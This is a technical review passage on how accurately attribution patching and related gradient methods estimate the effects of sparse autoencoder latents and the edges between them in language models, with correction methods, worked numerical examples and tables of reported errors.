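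This table compares different edits, using some of the ablations in the country and language task in Gemma-2-9B. Edit length combines the changes at all the ablated tokens. Each set contains ten latents chosen by gradient, and its estimate is the sum of the ten separate estimates.

| Prompt | Ablated | Edit length | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Latent ranked 1st by the screening | 97.0 | +0.012 | +0.015 |
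| Turkey | Latent ranked 23rd by the screening | 24.2 | +0.224 | +0.201 |
| Turkey | Set of ten | 85.7 | +0.479 | +0.381 |
| Lebanon | Set of ten | 88.2 | +0.187 | +0.188 |
| Italy | Latent ranked 23rd by the screening | 17.9 | +0.019 | +0.017 |
| Italy | Set of ten | 91.3 | +0.316 | −0.066 |

The longest edit in the table has one of the smallest errors. Ablating the Lebanon and Italy sets gives edits of nearly the same length, but the Lebanon estimate is almost exact and the Italy estimate has the wrong sign. The prompt and the direction of the edit affect the error at least as much as the edit's length does. In the error formula, the factor vⱼᵀHvⱼ can vary more than the squared change in activation.

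Interactions between latents might explain the Italy result, since the gradient estimate adds up ten separate effects. Across all the tasks, interactions accounted for more than half of the error for sets of latents only in Gemma-2-9B, the model in this example. In the other three models, at least half of the error came from the estimates of the latents' individual effects.

Size alone also doesn't explain Zhang and Wang's medians well. A single MLP neuron normally contributes much less to the residual stream than an attention head, yet their median errors in Pythia-410M were almost equal. Changing a neuron's input is also a tiny edit, but its median error was about eight times as large.

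A short edit with no nonlinearity at its own site makes estimates for residual-stream latents more likely to be accurate, but does not guarantee it, as the early layers of Pythia-70M and the later results on Gemma show. Researchers can use the length of the edit to decide which estimates to check first, but estimates for short edits still need checking.

### Which layers and tokens the checks cover

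Of the three groups, only Marks and colleagues covered a whole model, and their estimates were least accurate at its start. Guo and colleagues tested one layer per model, and Zhang and Wang tested two layers out of twelve, neither near the start. These two studies therefore can't show how accuracy changes with depth. Both also used only residual stream SAEs, so the only direct evidence about latents in MLP and attention outputs comes from Marks and colleagues' tests on Pythia-70M.

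The true effect of ablating a latent depends on the choice of tokens. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, ablated latents at one token at a time and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting point with slightly different settings and split the variance of the measured effects by source. Differences between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variance, more than differences between latents and between SAEs combined. The token's position, the latent's activation there, and that activation's rank among the latent's activations together explained only 0.5% of the variation between tokens.

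Researchers commonly ablate a latent at the token where it is most active. In Gemma-2-2B, any two of Noël's SAEs agreed on that token for only 13.9% of latents. Noël also reviewed five papers that ablate single latents and found that most don't state which token they used. One exception is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which used a single hand-picked token in its case studies.

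Noël didn't test gradient estimates, and attribution patching always gives zero for the KL divergence used in these experiments. But the findings imply that when estimates are compared with ablations, both have to cover the same tokens. If a researcher sums the estimates over a whole prompt but ablates the latent only where it is most active, the two numbers can disagree even when the gradient is perfectly accurate.

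The three direct checks handle tokens differently. Each point in the plots by Marks and colleagues is one latent at one token. Guo and colleagues ablated each latent at every token but the first, so each true effect they measured is a total across tokens. Positive and negative effects at different tokens can cancel in that total, which makes the percentage error larger than at any one token. Changing several tokens at once can also introduce curvature, because later attention layers combine them. An estimate that is accurate for each token separately may therefore be less accurate for the whole prompt.

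Ablating a latent makes the largest change at the token where it is most active, so testing only that token would make the gradient estimate look less accurate than averaging over every token where the latent fires. That average would include many weak activations, whose effects are usually easy to estimate.

Edit length causes a similar problem when comparing latents. In Noël's measurements, the median edit length was 3.6 for the tenth of latents that fire least often and 14.8 for the tenth that fire most often. Dividing each effect by its edit length reversed the result of one comparison between a trained SAE and a partly random one. The same division would not change the percentage error of each gradient estimate, but it could greatly change the correlation between estimated and real effects across latents, because long edits with large effects would no longer dominate it.

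## How can bad estimates be found and corrected?

The surest way to correct a doubtful estimate is to ablate the latent and rerun the model. That takes one forward pass per latent, so a correction method is worth using only if it takes less compute or points to latents the researcher would not otherwise have ablated. Researchers developed almost all of these methods for attention heads and neurons, and only two of the methods below, the curvature correction and RelP, have results on SAE latents.

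### Recomputing attention exactly

Gradients are a poor guide to changes in queries and keys when attention is saturated. Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by recomputing the softmax exactly. For the queries, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save the queries.
2. Run it on the original prompt, save the keys and attention weights, and do a backward pass to get the gradient of the metric with respect to each attention weight.
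3. Combine the saved queries with the original keys and apply the softmax. This gives the exact attention weights that each head would have after the patch.
4. Multiply each weight's change by its gradient, and add up the results for each query.

In the earlier example of a saturated attention weight, step 3 gives the full drop of 0.863, whereas the gradient estimate was only 0.106. Any remaining error comes from later computations that use the attention weights.

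Keys are harder because one key affects the attention weights of every later token. Recomputing all of them naively takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues found a method that takes no more compute than ordinary attention. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

This works only when the edited component is a query or a key. A latent in the residual stream feeds into the queries and keys of many heads in every later layer, so a researcher would have to recompute the softmax for each latent in each of those heads. Kramár and colleagues tested the fix on attention components and discuss SAEs only as a possible application. When the researcher averages over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and other sites that don't come immediately before a nonlinearity,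 a description that fits latents in the residual stream fairly well.

### Undoing cancellation

A second fix by Kramár and colleagues, GradDrop, is for components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the model, each time zeroing the gradient that flows through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. Each pass gives one estimate of the component's effect. GradDrop adds up the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because the pass that blocks the component's own layer gives zero.

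Take the earlier example of cancelling effects of +10 and −9, where the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = +0.1 instead of +1. Suppose that the component is a neuron in a ten-layer model and that the indirect effect passes through one later layer. In GradDrop, the pass that blocks the neuron's own layer gives 0, the pass that blocks the later layer gives 10, and the other eight give 0.1 each. The score is

(10 + 8 × 0.1) / 9 = 1.2

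This is so close to the true effect only by coincidence. If the gradient had been exactly right, the score would have been (10 + 8 × 1) / 9 = 2, twice the true effect. GradDrop makes such a neuron hard to overlook, but it is less suitable for measuring the size of an effect, and it discards the sign.

GradDrop requires one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that computation if the researcher reuses intermediate results. On a single pair of prompts in Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the rankings of the neurons that had been missed most badly. It helped less on averages over many prompts, where cancellation is less of a problem. Kramár and colleagues did not test it on latents, but nothing in the method is specific to neurons, since the cancellation happens in later layers.

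Kramár and colleagues call the combination of the two fixes AtP\*. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version and tested it on Pythia-410M. The median error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for the inputs of neurons.

### Bounding the effects that the ranking missed

Even with these fixes, the ranking may miss a component with a large effect. Kramár and colleagues propose a statistical check on the components that the researcher has not ablated. They patch many random subsets of components, including each component with a fixed probability. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect. Every run provides information about every component, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number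 of components.

The estimates are noisy because each run also includes the effects of everything else in the subset. Kramár and colleagues therefore use a t-test to find how large an effect they can rule out for each component. The smallest effect size they can rule out for every remaining component is an upper bound on the missed effects. They applied this to components outside the top 1,024. In one test with a large missed effect, the bound fell to the size of that effect after fairly few samples. In another test, with no large missed effect, the bound kept falling as they added samples.

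The bound assumes that effects add up and that the subsets' effects are roughly normally distributed. The first assumption is uncertain for latents, because Guo and colleagues found interactions between them in Gemma-2-9B. But they chose those latents because they seemed important, and random subsets of low-ranked latents might interact less. Nobody seems to have tried the check on latents.

### Adding the curvature back

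Zhang and Wang compute the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, which attribution patching drops, and add it to the estimate. The Hessian H itself would be enormous. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 coordinates, it would have 5.3 million entries at every site and token. But the correction needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product, which a researcher can get without building H:

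1. Do a backward pass to get the gradient g, and have the software keep a record of how it computed g.
2. Take the dot product g · δ, which is the attribution patching estimate.
3. Do a second backward pass to differentiate that number with respect to the activation vector. Since δ is constant, the result is Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it, and add it to the estimate.

On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

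The multi-step version splits the edit into K equal parts, applies the same correction at the start of each part, and adds up the results. This table continues the example of the metric s(f − 2) under zero ablation, where s is the logistic function.

| Activation f | True effect | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.150 | −0.197 | −0.151 | −0.150 |
| 2 | −0.381 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.383 |
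| 3 | −0.612 | −0.590 | −0.999 | −0.623 |
| 6 | −0.863 | −0.106 | −0.412 | −0.888 |

One step is almost exact for the small edit at f = 1, and it recovers about half of the true effect at f = 6. At f = 3 it makes a good estimate much worse, because it extrapolates from the curvature at the starting point, and the logistic curve bends the other way below f = 2. Five steps are accurate in every row.

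Zhang and Wang derive a bound on the remaining error. Let L be a limit on how fast the curvature changes along the path. One step leaves an error of at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the edit. With K steps, each part has length ‖δ‖/K and contributes at most L‖δ‖³/(6K³), so the total is at most

L‖δ‖³ / (6K²)

Doubling the number of steps should therefore cut the error to about a quarter. In the example at f = 6, the estimate is off by 0.025 with five steps and by 0.006 with ten. The bound isn't a practical guarantee, because nobody knows L for a real network. Zhang and Wang estimated L for attention heads in GPT-2 from three points on each path, and the actual error exceeded the resulting bound in 18% of cases.

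### How well the curvature correction works

Zhang and Wang's main test covers attention heads on 14 model-task pairs, five of which are in the table. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
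| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

In Pythia-410M, correcting the estimate with one step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to edits so large that the curvature at the starting point poorly predicts the curvature along the rest of the path. Using five steps fixed the overshoot, but the estimates were only slightly better than with no correction.

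On factual recall, these integrated gradients left about 40% error in Gemma-2-2B, and in Pythia-410M, going from ten steps to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. This is odd because they move one head at a time, so they should converge to the true effect with enough steps, and Zhang and Wang treat their accuracy as the best attainable. Curvature probably doesn't cause most of the remaining error. One possible explanation is a mismatch between the edit they estimated and the edit they measured, though Zhang and Wang don't discuss this.

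How much the correction helps also depends on the site. It reduced the median error by 56–67% for the inputs of neurons, but by only 2–7% for their outputs. When tested directly on latents, on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, it reduced the mean absolute error by 81.5% at layer 5 and by 85.5% at layer 9 (from 0.00067 to 0.00010). These reductions are larger than the neuron results would suggest, since ablating a latent resembles editing a neuron's output.

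These reductions made little practical difference, since the uncorrected estimates already agreed closely with the true effects. Zhang and Wang tested latents only in GPT-2. A test on the Gemma models would be more useful, because Guo and colleagues found much weaker agreement there.

### One product for all latents, or one for each

The correction takes little compute only if a single Hessian-vector product can be used for many components. Zhang and Wang describe computing one product for all components and reading each component's correction from its own coordinates. But those coordinates also include the component's interactions with every other component in the product.

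For the earlier metric ab with a = 2 and b = 3, attribution patching correctly gives −6 for each latent, and the metric has no curvature in either latent alone. In the joint product, however, the correction for latent a is half of (−2) × (−3), or +3. This changes the estimate to −3, the same wrong answer that integrated gradients gave on the joint path.

Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each latent avoids the interactions, but each correction then takes longer than the ablation it is meant to replace. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed both operations on attention heads in a Qwen3 model. One product took as long as about 15 ablations, partly because the ablations ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. It is not clear whether Zhang and Wang computed separate products for their results on latents.

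### A score for flagging unreliable estimates

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |½δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A high score R means the estimate is unreliable. If R is 0.1, curvature changes the estimate by about a tenth, and if R is 1, curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. In the logistic example, R is 2.9 at f = 6, where attribution patching badly underestimates the effect. But R is zero at f = 2, although the estimate is 31% too large, and 0.69 at f = 3, although the estimate is nearly right. These mismatches occur because R does not measure how the curvature changes further along the path.

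Zhang and Wang tested how well the score detects bad estimates, meaning those with errors of more than 50%, on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The AUROC was 0.70 (0.5 is chance). A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of the unflagged ones, so the threshold is more reliable when it passes an estimate than when it flags one.

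The score works best on the components that matter most. Zhang and Wang split the components into quarters by the size of the edit, and again by the size of the true effect. In all but the lowest quarter, the AUROC was above 0.97 in every model they tested. The underestimated head in layer 4 of GPT-2 had a score of 1.32, and the one-step correction moved it from 27th to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th.

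Zhang and Wang also used the score, R, to decide which heads to correct. On GPT-2, correcting only the heads with scores above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. This saving is hard to interpret because the numerator of R is the one-step correction, so computing the score already requires computing the correction. The score makes more sense as a way to choose which components to ablate, or which to give a multi-step correction. Zhang and Wang did not test it on latents.

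### Learning the error from a few ablations

Zhang and colleagues take a different approach, which they call Guided-AP. They ablate a few components, see how wrong the estimates were, and use those errors to correct the estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, with a budget of 256 ablations per layer, the method is:

1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the absolute size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
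3. Ablate 64 components, eight chosen at random from each group, and subtract each one's estimate from its true effect.
4. Take the median of these 64 errors and add it to the estimate of every component that has not been ablated.
5. Spend the other 192 ablations on the components with the largest estimates, and use the measured effects for every component ablated.

If five sampled errors were −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and +0.40, the median would be −0.02, and adding it to an estimate of 0.05 would give 0.03. The mean would be +0.06 because of the one outlier, and adding it would shift most estimates the wrong way. In the experiments, correcting with the median worked better than correcting with the mean in all nine combinations of a model and a task.

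The shift helps when most errors have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues found that at least three quarters of the errors shared a sign in roughly half of the cases they examined in Gemma-2-9B.

A natural baseline uses the same computing time to ablate the components with the largest estimates and leaves the other estimates unchanged. For the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had a mean absolute error 17% lower than this baseline on the John and Mary task, 20% lower on verb agreement and 26% lower on factual recall. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 ablations cover only 1% of a layer's neurons, the error was 14–18% lower.

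The sample must be random because the errors of neurons with large estimates are not typical of the others. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error of the 256 top-ranked neurons and applied it to the rest, the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks in Gemma.

Zhang and colleagues also timed the alternatives on Gemma-2-9B. This table is for the John and Mary task and gives the error as the sum of the absolute errors, as a percentage of the sum of the absolute true effects. The gain from Guided-AP looks larger here because this measure gives more weight to prompts with small effects than the mean absolute error does.

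| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Ablate the top estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| One-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 19 |
| Five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Ablate every neuron | 0% | 125 |

Applying the five-step correction to 256 neurons took longer than ablating all 14,336. This is strong evidence against using curvature to correct components one at a time, at least for neurons and with this software.

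However, all the errors in the table are small, and Guided-AP barely changed which neurons ranked highest. It and the simpler method both found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Adding the same small number to thousands of estimates reduces the average error and makes totals more accurate, but it can't correct the estimate for a neuron whose large effect the gradient missed. A researcher who only wants to find the most important latents would gain little from the shift.

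The second version of Guided-AP corrects estimates averaged over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured 1,600 effects of attention heads across 50 prompts and calculated the average error for each head they measured. They then added that error to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts, without ablating any heads there. For factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 79% in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Qwen3-8B, although only 13–18% of the heads had measured errors.

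Those percentages compare the method with uncorrected attribution patching. Guided-AP did worse than using the same budget to ablate the components with the top estimates in every setting with 100 prompts, and in ten of twelve settings with 1,000 prompts. These counts include a variant that learns the errors from curvature. Where the correction helped at all, Zhang and colleagues project that it would break even after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

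The correction also increased the error by 52% on one task, John and Mary, in Qwen2.5-7B. A correction improves a head's estimates only if it has the same sign as their average error and is less than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and they think the errors on those prompts were not representative.

Guided-AP was tested only on neurons and attention heads, with sparse features suggested as future work. For latents, it should sample only active ones and add the median error only to their estimates. Zero-ablating an inactive latent has no effect, so its estimate of zero is already exact, and adding the median error would make it worse. At a single token, there may be only 60 active latents, fewer than the budget of 256, so a researcher could ablate them all.

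### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules for tracing an output back through a network. During the backward pass, it treats attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation as constants, treats an activation function as multiplication by a constant, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two values. It takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching. For the outputs of whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, its correlation with true effects on the John and Mary task was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching, though the gains for attention outputs were smaller. Holding the attention weights constant leaves out any effect a latent has by changing where a head attends, so RelP could miss latents that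 work only in that way. Jafari and colleagues used RelP on SAE latents in Pythia-70M, but they tested whole circuits and did not compare individual scores with ablations. Li and Subramani found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between RelP's scores for heads and MLP blocks and those from integrated gradients on blended inputs, so the two methods can't both closely match the ranking by true effects.

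GIM, by Edin and colleagues, also changes only the backward pass, but it is designed to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together. It recomputes each softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the attention more evenly. With two tokens and a temperature of 2, a weight of 0.982 becomes 0.881, where the curve is steeper and the gradient is less likely to vanish. GIM also holds the normalisation divisor constant and halves gradients at multiplications. Halving corrects the double counting in the attention score 20X², but gives half the right answer when an ablation changes only the query or only the key. Zhang and Wang found that GIM made the estimates for the five most important heads less accurate on 12 of 13 tasks, raising the error from 18% to 55% on the John and Mary task in GPT-2. However, they measured the true effects by changing one head at a time,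 which is not what GIM is designed to estimate. Edin and colleagues tested GIM on connections between components and on input tokens, but not on latents.

Both methods hold the divisor constant, which can make an estimate more or less accurate. In the earlier normalisation example, the latent's activation is 6 and the rest of the vector has length 2, so the divisor is √40, or about 6.32. For a later layer that reads along the latent's direction, a constant divisor gives a predicted zero-ablation effect of −6/6.32 = −0.949, which is exactly right. For a layer that reads along the rest of the vector, it predicts no change, while the true change is +0.684 and attribution patching predicts +0.285.

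### A screening procedure for latents

A researcher could combine these methods as follows. The times assume the earlier example of 156,000 active latents in 26 layers, where ablating every latent individually would take 52 minutes.

1. Choose the metric, the reference value and the tokens, and use the same ones for the estimates and the ablations. Hold the SAE error term fixed in both.
2. Score every latent whose activation would change, using attribution patching. The previous section's comparisons with real latent ablations are direct evidence for this step. For early layers, add integrated gradients, which did better there in Pythia-70M.
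3. Ablate latents one at a time from the top of the ranking, and continue well past the point where the true effects become too small to matter. This step needs no further evidence, because the measurements are exact. A thousand ablations take 20 seconds.
4. Ablate a random sample of the remaining active latents, drawn equally from those with high, middling and low estimates. These measurements are exact too, and 64 per layer take about 33 seconds. If none of the 64 has a large effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the remaining latents in that layer do. With 6,000 active latents in a layer, that could still be nearly 300.
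5. Look for rare misses by ablating the latents with the largest edits, those for which attribution patching and integrated gradients disagree, and those with high reliability scores. No direct evidence shows that any of these signs picks out badly estimated latents. The edit's length looks the least promising, since it was a poor guide to the error in Guo and colleagues' example.
6. Patch random subsets of the unchecked latents to put an upper bound on what the ranking missed. This step also lacks direct evidence on latents, and the bound will be wrong if the latents interact strongly.
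7. If the sizes of the effects matter as well as the ranking, add the median error from step 4 to the estimates of the active latents that remain. Nobody has tested this shift on latents, so the researcher should ablate a second random sample to check that it reduces the error.

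## How do estimates fail for connections between latents?

A list of important latents doesn't show how they work together. If one latent responds to plural subjects and a later one promotes "are", the edge between them in a circuit records how much the earlier latent drives the later one. Researchers estimate edges from gradients too, but the later latent's activation comes from an SAE encoder, whose output can jump. These jumps can make the estimate of an edge badly wrong, though they don't affect the score of a single latent.

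### From node scores to edge scores

Let u be the activation of an upstream latent and d the activation of a downstream one. The true effect of the edge from u to d is the change in the metric when d takes the value it would have if u were ablated, while everything else that u feeds directly keeps its original value. Measuring this takes one run that ablates u and records the new value of d, and a second run that sets d to that value in an otherwise unmodified model.

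Marks and colleagues estimate the effect as

estimate = (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)(r − u)

where r is the reference value for u. Suppose u is 4 and the researcher sets it to zero, so it changes by −4. If ∂d/∂u is 0.5, the predicted change in d is −2. If ∂m/∂d is 0.3, the estimated effect on the metric is −0.6.

The middle factor depends on both SAEs and on the layers between them. For an active downstream latent it is

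∂d/∂u = e · (Jv)

Here v is the upstream latent's decoder direction, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later activation vector with respect to the earlier one. The downstream latent's encoder direction, which the encoder uses to compute the latent's score, is e. If the downstream latent is inactive, the derivative is zero, so the estimate gives it no edge.

One backward pass from a downstream latent gives the edges into it from every upstream latent. An SAE error term is a vector, so Marks and colleagues first reduce it to a single number, which avoids a separate backward pass for each coordinate. They compute the gradient of the metric at the error term, treat that gradient as a constant, and take its dot product with the error term. One backward pass from this number gives all the edges into the error term.

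The edge estimate applies the linear approximation twice, once to predict the change in d and once to predict the metric's response. The two errors multiply:

estimate / true effect = (predicted change in d / true change in d) × (slope × true change in d / true effect)

If each factor on the right is 0.5, the estimate is a quarter of the true effect. If one is 0.5 and the other is 2, the errors cancel and the estimate is correct. Accurate estimates for nodes therefore don't guarantee accurate estimates for edges, and the accuracy plots by Marks and colleagues cover only nodes.

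### Subtracting the indirect paths

A latent in the residual stream at one layer can influence a latent in the residual stream at the next layer directly, because whatever it adds to the stream stays there. It can also act through the attention and MLP blocks in between. The circuit already has edges into and out of the latents in those blocks, so an edge that included their influence would count it twice. Marks and colleagues subtract it:

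direct derivative = ∂d/∂u − Σ (∂d/∂w)(∂w/∂u)

The sum runs over every node w between u and d, including the SAE error terms.

Suppose the total derivative ∂d/∂u is 0.9, raising u by one unit raises an MLP latent by 0.5, and raising that latent by one unit raises d by 0.8. The path through the MLP latent contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and subtracting this from the total leaves 0.5 for the direct edge. With the other numbers as before, the direct edge gets −0.6 and the path through the MLP latent gets −0.48. Without the subtraction, the direct edge would get −1.08, and the circuit would count the −0.48 twice.

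In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, unlike in Pythia models, a path can go through both the attention block and the MLP block of the same layer. If every derivative in the formula includes all paths, the sum removes this one twice, once for the attention latent and once for the MLP latent, so one of the derivatives has to exclude it.

The subtraction is exact for tiny changes. For a full ablation, each derivative only approximates the effect, so if a direct edge is a small difference between two large quantities, its estimate can be mostly error.

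### Why the encoder now matters

The next SAE encodes whatever vector it receives, and with TopK selection, a small change in one score can switch one latent on and another off.

For example, an SAE with k = 2 might have three latents with encoder scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so the first two are active. If an ablation at an earlier layer lowers only the second score, by 0.2, the third latent replaces the second when the SAE selects again.

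| Latent | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after | True change | Change predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | +2.9 | 0 |

The gradient predicts every score correctly but misses nearly all of the change in activations, because the derivative is valid only while the selection of latents stays the same, and here the selection changes. Curvature doesn't contribute to this error. Integrated gradients doesn't correct it unless the researcher also applies the selection rule to the predicted scores.

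JumpReLU activations also jump at a threshold, but each latent has its own threshold, so one latent switching off doesn't let another switch on. With a plain ReLU, a latent that falls below zero was already close to zero, so the change is small.

### How often the selection changes

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how common these swaps are. Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, with each pair covering the residual stream at two consecutive layers. Most of the SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 latents active. At 512 tokens from different stretches of text, Li zeroed each active upstream latent in turn and recomputed the downstream activations exactly.

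Zeroing one latent changed which downstream latents were active in 74–89% of cases, and even reducing its activation by a tenth did so in 19–25%. Only 16 of the tens of thousands of downstream latents can be active at once, so there is usually one just below the cutoff, the score of the lowest-ranked active latent. The latents that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations, so the gradient misses most of that change.

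Li's remedy, the margin graph, predicts how every downstream score will change, including the scores of inactive latents, then reapplies TopK. It would give exactly the right answer in the example above. Li proves that the method is always exact when the layers between the two SAEs respond linearly to the edit, so any remaining error comes from curvature in those layers.

The next table gives the median relative error after zeroing one latent. Relative error is the length of the error in the predicted change in activations, divided by the length of the true change. Predicting no change gives a relative error of 1, and the gradient's prediction in the three-latent example gives 0.97.

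| SAE pair | Original selection kept | Selection recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| The same model and layers, ReLU SAEs | 0.075 | 0.022 |

On the TopK pairs, the usual estimate is only 20–26% better than predicting no change. Recomputing which latents TopK selects removes most of the error. This requires ranking all the latents again, because comparing each predicted score with the old cutoff helped very little. Across ablations and milder edits on the first pair, the error was 0.564 with the old selection, 0.516 with the old cutoff, and 0.033 with a new ranking.

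The ReLU pair had an error of only 0.075 without any correction. At least one latent crossed zero in 69% of its ablations, but the latents that crossed accounted for just 5% of the squared change. The ReLU and TopK SAEs were also trained differently, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the shapes of the two rules would lead one to expect a gap of this size. Samuel Marks released the ReLU SAEs, which have the same training settings as those in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. This problem therefore probably has little effect on the original Pythia-70M circuits, but it could greatly affect circuits built the same way on TopK SAEs. Li didn't test a JumpReLU pair, so it is unclear how large the error would be for the Gemma Scope SAEs.

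Recomputing the selection helps less when several latents change together. On the first pair in the table, the estimate for zeroing all 16 active latents had an error of 0.670 with the selection recomputed and 0.631 with the old selection kept. Curvature matters for edits this large. Using integrated gradients with five steps and then recomputing the selection reduced the error to 0.124.

Li also derives a test of which predicted selections to trust. If L limits how fast the Jacobian changes along an edit δ, the error in a latent's predicted score is at most

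½ L ‖e‖ ‖δ‖²

A latent's predicted state is safe if its score is further from the cutoff than its own possible error plus the largest possible error of any latent on the other side. Nobody knows L exactly, so Li estimated it from three points on each edit and also rejected very large edits. The test accepted 59–87% of predicted states, and every accepted state was correct. However, a high acceptance rate is easy to achieve because most latents are inactive and stay inactive. On the public pairs, the test accepted only 6–29% of predictions that a latent would be active after a zero ablation.

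Near-ties at the cutoff also make graphs hard to compare. Li trained SAEs on the same activations from six random seeds and rewrote each one's graph in terms of another's latents. Using all of the other SAE's latents reproduced 85% of the graph, measured by squared edge weights. Using only its active latents reproduced 47%. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop. An edge's presence can therefore depend on whether a latent fell just above or just below the cutoff in one training run.

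### Better activations, worse outputs

Li tested whether more accurate predictions of downstream activations also give a more accurate prediction of the model's output. The test used verb agreement with the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, on prompts such as "The teacher near the cabinets". The metric was the correct verb's logit minus the incorrect verb's. Li altered one layer 3 latent at a time and recorded the true change in the metric. Li then patched each set of predicted layer 4 activations into the original run and checked how closely the result matched that change. The SAE error term at layer 4 kept its original value.

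| Layer 4 activations patched in | Mean error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Predicted, original selection kept | 0.146 |
| The same, with random inactive latents switched on | 0.185 |
| Unchanged | 0.237 |
| Exact, from rerunning the model | 0.269 |
| Predicted, selection recomputed | 0.285 |

Recomputing the selection nearly doubled the error and did worse than assuming that nothing changed. Predictions were poor even with the exact activations (fourth row), so the problem isn't the margin graph's estimates of which latents switch on.

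The cause is the SAE error term. In the three-latent example, B's contribution of 3.0 along its direction disappears and C's contribution of 2.9 along another direction appears. If the two directions are at right angles, the SAE's reconstruction moves by

√(3.0² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.2

But the activation vector may have moved by as little as 0.2, which is enough to lower B's score by 0.2 if B's encoder direction has length one. The error term must therefore have moved by about 4 to cancel most of the swap. A patch that includes the swap but keeps the old error term gives the later layers a change that never happened in the model.

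Li's measurements fit this account. On the public TopK pairs, the contribution of the latents that switched on or off was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the whole change in the activation vector. Patching in the exact activations and the recomputed error term reproduced the true change in the metric almost perfectly.

Keeping the old selection leaves out both the swap and the change in the error term that would cancel it, so the two omissions partly offset each other. The prediction still isn't good, since its error is 62% of the error from predicting no change. Li tested only one SAE pair and one task, and dropped a planned second task, repeating a sequence of words, because the model got it right on too few prompts.

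Marks and colleagues include SAE error terms as nodes, so for a tiny change in u, the edges into all the latents and the error term at a site add up to the correct effect through that site, whichever latents are active. The division of that effect among the latents can still be wrong. To find out which latents an ablation will switch on, a researcher has to recompute the selection of active latents. Predicting the output then also requires the new error term.

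### Chains of edges

Circuits usually have more than two layers, and one way to follow an effect through them is to chain the predictions from latent to latent. Li tried this across layers 3, 4 and 5 of Pythia-70M. One version predicted the changes in the layer 4 latents, decoded them into an activation vector, and passed that through the next block to predict the layer 5 latents. Its median relative error was 0.884 with the old selection kept at each layer and 0.999 with the selection recomputed. Using the exact changes in the layer 4 latents hardly helped, giving 0.996.

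The error fell to 0.053 when Li took one derivative through both blocks and used an SAE only at the end. The other chains leave out the change in the layer 4 error term and so lose most of the signal. It is therefore better to compute the effect of a layer 3 latent on a layer 5 latent through the residual stream than to multiply the edges along the way.

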